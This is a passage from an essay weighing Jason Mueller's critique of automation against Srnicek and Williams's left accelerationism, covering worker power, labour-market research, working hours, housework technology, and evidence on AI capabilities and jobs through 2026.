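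They could answer that these supply chains hurt unions because employers can threaten to move the work elsewhere, and that common ownership would remove the threat. Low stocks can also give workers leverage, because a blockage in one place quickly affects many others. The container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal for six days in March 2021, which cost shipping companies almost $10 billion, by Baker's figure. But this doesn't make the speed itself worth having. One of Srnicek and Williams's better arguments for global logistics is that growing some food in New Zealand and shipping it to Britain has a smaller carbon footprint than growing it in Britain, but this only supports keeping the ships, not next-day delivery.

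The warehouse would still have its database, lifting equipment and trucks without the individual timing, automated warnings and next-day promise. Mueller might not object to most of what remains, and left accelerationists might not miss what was removed. Whether to call the result a repurposed Amazon or a replacement for it is mostly a question of wording. A reviewer in Marxist Left Review, which is sympathetic to Mueller, takes a similar middle position, calling it "too simplistic" to expect workers to take over global supply chains as they are, because people can't always separate a technology from the social relations that produced it.

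Mueller has another objection, which applies even if every part of the warehouse is salvageable. He argues in *Decelerate Now* that as Amazon and Walmart grow, their profits go to billionaires who fund causes such as tax cuts and school privatisation. The longer the left waited to take over the warehouse, the stronger its owner would be. But Srnicek and Williams don't advise waiting. They want to start repurposing now, and they tell workers to reject surveillance and machines that only speed up the job.

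### Who would have the power to do it?

In 2015, Srnicek and Williams answered a group of critics in *Reinventing the Future*, published in The Disorder of Things. Two of the critics, whom they call Aggie and Tom, had complained that the demand for full automation ignores people at its "sharp end". Mueller makes a similar complaint in his book, which appeared more than five years later. Srnicek and Williams repeated their argument that cheap labour holds automation back. They said the demand for full automation "would make no sense" unless it was also a demand for higher wages and more power for the workers it affects most.

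This explains why employers would want to automate, but not what happens to workers' power once the machines are running, which is Mueller's question. Suppose warehouse workers win higher wages, and their employer buys robots that cut the labour it needs by a fifth. If orders don't grow, it can keep everyone on only by cutting the working week from forty hours to thirty-two. If the shorter week comes late, some people lose their jobs, the others become easier to replace, and the union enters the next negotiation weaker.

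Srnicek and Williams come close to conceding this in *Inventing the Future*. If postcapitalism is to be reached by automating manufacturing, they write, the industrial working class "was inevitably going to lose its power in the process". They conclude that the movement needs a wider base, including students, single mothers and people without jobs, and that it must find new points of leverage. A basic income would make these people less dependent on employers.

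That is a better answer to Mueller than the one in the 2015 reply, but it makes people more dependent on the government. Warehouse workers can stop a warehouse by striking, but people who live on a basic income can't put pressure on anyone by refusing to collect it. They would need votes and protests to defend it against a hostile government.

### Later statements

Srnicek, Williams and Bastani are not known to have replied directly to Mueller. Bastani had taken the opposite view before Mueller's book came out. According to Resilience's *Redwashing Capital* (2019), which is critical of him, he wrote in the *New York Times* that refusing to adapt capitalist technologies was a failure of imagination. That doesn't really answer Mueller, who can imagine other uses for technology but worries about what it does to workers in the meantime.

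Few people on the left now call themselves accelerationists. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, says the left-wing movement survives in "more sober and restrained forms", and attributes its decline partly to a lack of critical engagement with technology. Srnicek himself no longer likes the word, and discusses why in The Blockchain Socialist's *What is Left Accelerationism and Post-Work?*.

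Srnicek's recent work is about the companies that own the technology. According to the publisher's description of his latest book, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Nick Srnicek, Silicon Empires* (2025), AI looks likely to consolidate the power of the big technology companies. In The Blockchain Socialist's *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, he discusses why newer AI companies still depend on the infrastructure of the established ones. This makes free software a less useful precedent. Hackers could write a rival to a commercial program on computers they already had, but training a leading AI model takes data centres that only a few companies and governments can afford. Anyone who wanted to repurpose AI on that scale would have to take over some of those data centres or build public ones.

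The summary of Extrapolate's *AI, Capitalism and the Future of Work*, another interview with Srnicek, predicts more surveillance, insecurity and exploitation "unless politics changes". Mueller could agree with all of that, but it isn't a change of mind for Srnicek. In the 2015 reply, he and Williams already expected capitalism, on its current path, to produce some mixture of closed borders, environmental ruin and unpaid housework for women. Srnicek still seems to think that politics could change what technology does, though he now says more about the companies obstructing that change.

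## Does automation reduce work?

A shorter working week requires machines that save labour, even if politics decides who gets the free time. Mueller thinks automation has freed much less time than people expect, because machines mostly rearrange work, speed it up or move it to where customers don't see it.

Mueller's claim that automation doesn't reduce work only makes sense if it is about the total amount of work, since his own book describes many people who lost their jobs to machines. On this reading, work that disappears in one place comes back in another, often as a worse job or as something people do for free. One of his examples is American telephone operators, whose union president welcomed automation as a route to "longer vacations, shorter hours". Automatic dialling put thousands of them out of work, and those who stayed lost control over their pace. Mueller also accepts that postwar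 automation raised unemployment among Black Americans, because employers had kept them in the unskilled jobs that machines replaced first.

### Rearranged and hidden work

Mueller takes much of his economics from David Autor, whose 2015 article "Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?" tried to explain why automation hadn't abolished most work. Programmers could automate a task only if someone could spell out its rules. They could do this for a lot of clerical and repetitive factory work, which tended to pay middling wages. They couldn't do it for abstract work such as management, or for jobs like cooking and cleaning, which take flexibility and know-how that people can't put into words. Employment therefore grew in high-paid and low-paid jobs and shrank in between, a pattern economists call polarisation. Mueller sees this pattern as the decomposition of the working class that Italian Marxists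 had described in the car factories.

Autor supports only part of Mueller's claim. He thinks that machines do save labour, and that people remain employed because higher productivity makes them richer and they spend the money on other things. Agriculture employed 41 per cent of American workers in 1900 but only 2 per cent in 2000, because machinery abolished most farm work. Americans could have taken more of that saving as leisure, which is what left accelerationists want people to do with future savings.

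Mueller also gets Autor's evidence on pay wrong. He quotes Autor as saying that wage gains went disproportionately to people at the top and the bottom, but a few paragraphs later he writes that wages at the bottom deteriorate. The quoted passage contradicts that claim, although Autor did find weaker pay in jobs at the bottom after about 2000, which supports Mueller's claim for the later years.

Later events have weakened Mueller's fast-food example. In March 2018 the CaliBurger restaurant in Pasadena introduced Flippy, a robot that turned burgers, and retired it after one day. The owners said the staff dressed the burgers too slowly to keep up with it. Mueller called this "yet another fully automated dream" that had failed in practice. But Flippy went back to the grill within months, and its maker, Miso Robotics, then moved it on to frying. It cooked at the Dodgers' baseball stadium, and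 in 2022 the White Castle chain announced plans to put it in 100 restaurants. When a largely automated burger restaurant opened in Pasadena in 2024, with Flippy at the fryer, people still put the burgers together. Mueller was wrong to dismiss the robot, but it has taken over only one station in the kitchen.

Self-checkout supports Mueller's argument better. He cites researchers at the institute Data & Society, who found that shoppers disliked the machines and avoided them until managers cut staff and the queues for a cashier became unbearable. The remaining cashiers had to help customers and watch for theft, often at several machines at once, while shoppers did part of the work unpaid. Mueller concludes that automation "merely proliferates" work, but that doesn't follow. A shopper who used to wait while a cashier scanned the groceries now scans them instead. The shopper does more work, but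 the shopper and cashier together may spend less time than before.

Office software can have a similar effect. Mueller quotes a programmer who has to record his own days off in an "absence management" system, a task that administrative staff used to do. This change could easily increase the total time spent on the task, because a specialist who did it all day was probably quicker at it than a hundred programmers who each do it twice a year.

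Some of the work behind AI is hard to see, and the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri call it "ghost work". People label images to train a program, or quietly step in when the program fails, usually for a small payment per task. Mueller's book describes Samasource, a company that hired people from Kibera, a slum in Nairobi, and whose chief executive argued that higher wages would distort the local labour market. Mueller later told Computer Weekly that language models depend on people who spend eight hours a day looking at horrible material until they are too traumatised to continue.

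Ghost work is strong evidence about how AI companies treat workers, but weaker evidence about how much labour AI saves. A worker labels a picture once, and a company can use the label in every later copy of the program. Mueller doesn't compare the hours that go into building and supervising a system with the hours it replaces, which he would need to do to show that ghost work cancels out the saving.

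### Benanav's objection

The historian Aaron Benanav also rejects the left accelerationists' account of unemployment, but for a different reason. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he argues that demand for labour is weak because economies are growing slowly. He begins by noting that employment growth in any industry equals output growth minus growth in output per worker. Hasan's *Rage Against the Machines* reviews the book together with Mueller's and Jason E. Smith's *Smart Machines and Service Work*.

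If factory output grows by 5 per cent a year and output per worker by 3 per cent, employment grows by about 2 per cent. If output growth then falls to 1 per cent and productivity growth to 2 per cent, the factories lose about 1 per cent of their jobs each year, even though productivity is rising more slowly than before. Someone who saw only the job losses could wrongly conclude that automation had sped up. Benanav thinks something like this happened around the world after manufacturers built more capacity than they could use. People who couldn't find factory work took insecure jobs in services, where they had to compete on wages.

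Smith agrees about the stagnation but puts more of the blame on technology companies, which he says spent billions buying back their own shares instead of investing. He cites a Bank of England report that productivity growth in the decade to 2018 was the worst since the eighteenth century. Like Mueller, he thinks current automation replaces tasks more than whole jobs. He says a cash machine replaces the teller's labour with the customer's unpaid labour.

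Benanav's argument undermines the forecast in *Inventing the Future* more than Mueller's does. Srnicek and Williams knew that productivity growth was slow, but they still expected technology to greatly enlarge the surplus population. If Benanav is right, weak growth can explain the shortage of good jobs without faster automation. His argument also poses a problem for Mueller, because slowing technological change wouldn't create jobs if weak growth is the cause, though it might still protect working conditions for people who have jobs. Benanav's data end in 2017, so they can't show what AI will do.

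Benanav also thinks that proposals for a basic income put "the cart before the horse", because only well-organised workers could win an income large enough to strengthen them. His argument is close to Mueller's worry about the order in which things happen, though it doesn't mention machines.

### Hours of work

According to Computer Weekly's summary of Mueller's view, rising productivity in recent decades has led to people "generally working longer and harder". The claim about longer hours is wrong for most rich countries. The economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimated that full-time workers in 1870 worked about 3,100 hours a year in the United States, 3,300 in Germany and 2,750 in Britain. By 2017, the average worker in those countries worked about 1,750, 1,350 and 1,670 hours respectively. In Japan, annual hours fell from more than 2,100 in 1980 to about 1,600 in the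 early 2020s.

Mueller could make several fair objections to these figures. Starting in 1870 makes the fall in hours look larger, because factories had already lengthened the working year. Hans-Joachim Voth used court witnesses' accounts of their days to show that English working hours rose sharply between the mid-eighteenth century and about 1830. Some of the later fall also comes from the spread of part-time jobs, and not everyone who works part-time wants to. Averages per worker also don't show how families' total paid hours changed as more women took paid jobs. If both partners work 35 hours a week, they do more paid work between them than a couple with a single 45-hour job.

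The United States is his best case, since hours there have fallen only slightly since about 1980. The economist Juliet Schor even calculated in *The Overworked American* that employed Americans worked 163 hours more in 1987 than in 1969. Other researchers disputed the increase, using diaries in which people recorded their time. But productivity rose a lot over those decades, while American hours barely moved.

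The evidence that automation makes people work harder is stronger than the evidence that it makes them work longer. In a regular British survey of skills and employment, the share of workers who strongly agreed that their job required them to work very hard rose from 32 per cent in 1992 to 46 per cent in 2017. The economist Francis Green, who has long worked on the survey, links the rise partly to technology that lets managers keep tasks coming steadily. People may also have become more willing to describe their jobs as hard, so the survey is less reliable than a count of hours. Still, its results fit what Mueller reports from the car factories and warehouses.

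The long fall in working hours depended on both machines and politics. People in poor countries can't afford to work as little as Germans do. Alexander Bick and colleagues found that the average adult in low-income countries works about 50 per cent more hours than the average adult in rich ones. But productivity doesn't determine how the gains are split between free time and income. Many European governments adopted the eight-hour day within a year or two of the end of the First World War, when they feared revolution and unions were strong, though factories hadn't suddenly become more productive. In the United States, a 1938 law introduced the 40-hour standard.

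Germany and the United States have fairly similar output per hour, yet the average German works about 400 fewer hours a year. Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote attributed most of the gap in hours between Americans and Europeans to unions and labour regulation, while Edward Prescott attributed it to taxes. Part-time work also accounts for some of the German figure. If Alesina and his colleagues are even partly right, the comparison supports Mueller's view that free time comes through labour politics, but undermines his suggestion that higher productivity tends to make people work more. It is also consistent with Srnicek and Williams's separate demand for shorter hours.

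### The washing machine

Figures for annual working hours leave out housework. Here Mueller relies on the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, whose *More Work for Mother* (1983) examined American household technology between 1860 and 1960. The gas stove saved men from chopping wood and milled flour saved them from grinding grain, while women got new tasks. Mueller's example is the washing machine, which let families stop paying a laundress but left the housewife to do the washing herself. He quotes Cowan's finding that housework did not seem "one whit more convenient" over the century to the people who did it.

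Time-use studies support Cowan for the period she covers. Joann Vanek found that full-time housewives spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, although by then most had electricity, running water and a washing machine. Families had come to expect cleaner clothes and more varied meals. Cowan thought the machines had still achieved something, because one woman could now provide comforts that had once taken several servants, with much less heavy lifting.

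Suzanne Bianchi and colleagues found that American women's housework fell from 30 hours a week in 1965 to 17.5 in 1995, while men's doubled to about 10. Most of the important machines were already in homes by 1965, so they can't explain the timing of the decline. More women had paid jobs, families had fewer children, and men did a larger share of the housework. Perhaps the machines had made it possible to do less housework for decades before women were in a position to insist on it.

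Srnicek and the feminist theorist Helen Hester take up this problem in *After Work* (2023). They accept Cowan's finding and warn against expecting technology to free up time on its own. Higher standards of cleanliness and child-rearing used up much of the time saved, as did the layout of the single-family home, where each household cooks its own dinner and owns its own washing machine. A shared laundry can save labour that separate machines don't. Hester and Srnicek propose sharing more care beyond the family, building good public facilities and giving people more control over their time.

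This is a real change from *Inventing the Future*, which put full automation first. It also answers the complaint that post-work writers forget the work done at home. Mueller could accept nearly all of it. But Hester and Srnicek still want to use labour-saving technology wherever it helps. They think earlier machines failed to save time because of how people live with them, which is a reason to change the household but not to slow down the machines.

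### AI at the end of 2026

In 2021, Mueller made two claims about AI that no longer hold. Following Autor, he wrote that computers "cannot replicate the high levels of abstract thought" that managers need. He also wrote that AI regularly failed at things people find simple, such as recognising street signs. Driverless cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and AI agents do long technical tasks that require plenty of abstract thought.

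The best-known measure of this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. An AI agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR finds the length at which the agent would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the "50%-time horizon". It measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, and the agent usually finishes much faster.

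In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, METR released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the strongest models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. The figure of a week is approximate because METR had to estimate most of the human times for the new tasks.

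The models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests good enough to use. One recent model came close, which no model had done a year earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

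Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks like METR's greatly exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. Using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam calculated how long a real task can be if the agent has to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Faisal gives the results as 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Much depends on how often an employer can tolerate failure. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Such an agent can save a great deal of labour if someone can quickly tell good results from bad, but checking them becomes part of somebody's job.

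AI has made Mueller's examples out of date, but it hasn't yet refuted his general claim. METR warns that even a time horizon of a full working day wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that nobody can score automatically. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's researchers using agents to do more, with code written faster and more experiments run, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. But the work left for people is shrinking quickly, and Mueller can no longer assume, as he did in 2021, that each new system will need "a stratum of human labor that is all but ineradicable".

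### Jobs and pay

Chatbots do much the same work as call centre staff, but Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reported in August that employment in overseas call centres was still growing fast. Chatbots may still have replaced some workers. Employment abroad can rise while the worldwide total falls, if companies keep moving jobs out of richer countries, and it might have risen even faster without chatbots.

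Falling employment wouldn't prove that AI had eliminated jobs, because companies also cut staff when demand weakens or when they have hired too many people. The evidence would be stronger if companies that adopted chatbots had cut more jobs than similar companies that didn't adopt them.

Managers' plans give mixed evidence on whether automation reduces work. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 321 heads of customer service in September and October 2025. Thirty-one per cent had laid off front-line staff in response to AI or planned to by early 2027, while 85 per cent were expanding their staff's duties. Gartner calls the new tasks higher-value. Mueller would want to know whether staff also got more pay or more say in their work, and whether the easy calls that chatbots took over had given them a chance to rest between difficult ones.

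Who gets the income is a separate matter from who has a job. Benanav cites, and Hasan repeats, an estimate by Thomas Piketty and colleagues that the richest 1 per cent of the world's people received 27 per cent of all income growth between 1980 and 2016, while the poorest half received 12 per cent. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits fell from about 58 per cent of gross domestic income in 1970 to a little over half by the early 2020s.

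AI may push the American share down further, but most of the decline came before AI chatbots were available. The measure leaves out what self-employed people earn, and the total includes the wear and ageing of equipment. In an AI boom, a company that fills a data centre with chips that last a few years adds to that total, so the share can fall even if its workers are paid no less. The share also doesn't measure how much people work. It could keep falling while everyone kept the same job and hours, if the owners of the data centres took most of the extra income.
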